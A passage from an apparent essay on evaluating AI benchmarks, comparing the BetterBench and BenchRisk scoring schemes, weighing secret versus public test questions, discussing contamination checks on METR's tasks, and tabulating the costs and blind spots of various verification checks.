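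A checklist like this rewards developers for publishing a scorer, whether or not it works. DROP's official script would have earned points for being available. *BetterBench* also gives every criterion equal weight, so a contact address counts as much as code that lets others run the test. It doesn't assess whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents BenchRisk, a system that lists 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone who relies on it, along with 196 precautions. Each problem has a severity between 0 and 1, based on how much harm it could do, and starts with a likelihood of 1. A precaution lowers one or both, and the benchmark earns points equal to the drop in severity × likelihood. For example, the risk that developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8.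 Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points.

When several precautions address the same problem, BenchRisk multiplies their effects, so two that each halve the problem's likelihood reduce it to a quarter of its original value. This is right only if the precautions work independently. If they stop the same failures, the real likelihood stays closer to half.

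The scores also depend heavily on judgement. When five people separately scored BBQ, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions, with a kappa of 0.53, which counts as moderate agreement. The top benchmark, AILuminate, shares an author with BenchRisk. In future, benchmark developers are meant to score their own benchmarks without having to supply evidence. They know their own work best, but they also have the most to gain from a good score.

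McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between *BetterBench* and BenchRisk scores. They explain that the two systems measure different things, since *BetterBench* isn't built on the assumptions that model developers might game a test, that less qualified users might not read the documentation, or that a benchmark has to meet safety-critical needs in many settings. *BetterBench* also gives points for releasing the test data, while BenchRisk often gives them for keeping it secret. Both are useful as lists of questions to ask, but neither paper tests whether benchmarks with higher scores contain fewer errors, so readers shouldn't treat either score as a measure of accuracy. For instance, the doubled costs on HAL came from how the code added up its logs, which no reviewer would have found in the documentation.

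### Should test questions be secret?

BenchRisk's preference for secrecy is reasonable because published questions can end up in training data. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and its design public. They define the content as the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching replies to the key and the method of combining scores. The design covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

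A private AI test set can follow the example of the SAT, the American university admissions exam. The College Board keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. AI tests are harder to protect, because anyone who tests a model over the internet has to send its developer every question. A private set therefore needs new questions from time to time.

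Outsiders also have to trust whoever runs a private test, because they can't check its answer key for errors the way experts checked MMLU's. The organisation running the test may have a conflict of interest. Scale AI, for example, runs the private SEAL leaderboards and also sells model developers training data that may resemble the tests. NIST, the US standards institute, keeps its face-recognition test data secret too, but it is a government body with no product to sell.

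Secrecy also doesn't prevent selective reporting. Chatbot Arena's questions keep changing, but Truong, Wang and colleagues repeat a report that Meta tried 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the best result. Even if all 27 were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above their true level.

Their recommendation goes too far in keeping the scorer secret. The faults in DROP and MATH were in the rule for matching replies to the answer key, and outsiders helped to find them because they could read the code. Publishing the scorer while keeping the questions secret would preserve that check. Some scorers should still be kept secret, such as a judge model that a developer could use to filter a model's replies before they are scored.

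Another way to look for leaks is to compare a model's results with and without a benchmark's public tasks. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. For most models, METR found that leaving them out changed the 50% time horizon by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from almost 12 hours to just over 7. Leaked answers could explain that drop, but so could the kind of tasks removed. Most of the gap came from five public AI research tasks that METR took from a benchmark called RE-Bench, and Opus 4.6 is particularly good at that kind of work. Anthropic also told METR that it had not trained on the tasks. Choosing at random which tasks to publish would make such a comparison much easier to interpret.

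### What each check costs and misses

| Check | Main cost | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | A little programming | Cases nobody thought of, and faults between components |
| Reading logs | Staff time, or automated scanners | Rare faults, and errors that look like ordinary failures |
| Comparing a score with the reference | Up to $100 of runs | Small bugs, and bugs copied from the reference |
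| Scoring saved replies with two scorers | Almost nothing once the replies exist | Faulty prompts or limits, and bugs in both scorers |
| Version numbers | Record-keeping, then reruns | Changes outside the task that nobody recorded |
| A second harness | Engineers and a full set of new runs | Faults in shared tasks, scorers or statistics |
| Auditing the documents | Reviewers' time | Bugs in code that looks well documented |
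| Private questions | Writing and replacing questions | Wrong answers that outsiders can't see |

Scoring saved replies again with a reference scorer takes less work than comparing average scores and finds smaller bugs, so it should come first wherever a reference scorer exists. Someone should then read the replies on which the scorers disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree. For agents, reporting the share of attempts that reached the grader, as Liu proposes, takes about as little work, and auditing agents like those used on Terminal-Bench can point reviewers to suspicious tasks.

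A second harness is too expensive to use for every evaluation. It makes most sense when the result will affect a major decision, such as whether to release a model. If another group has already run the same test with separate code, a database of pooled results can provide part of that check for free.
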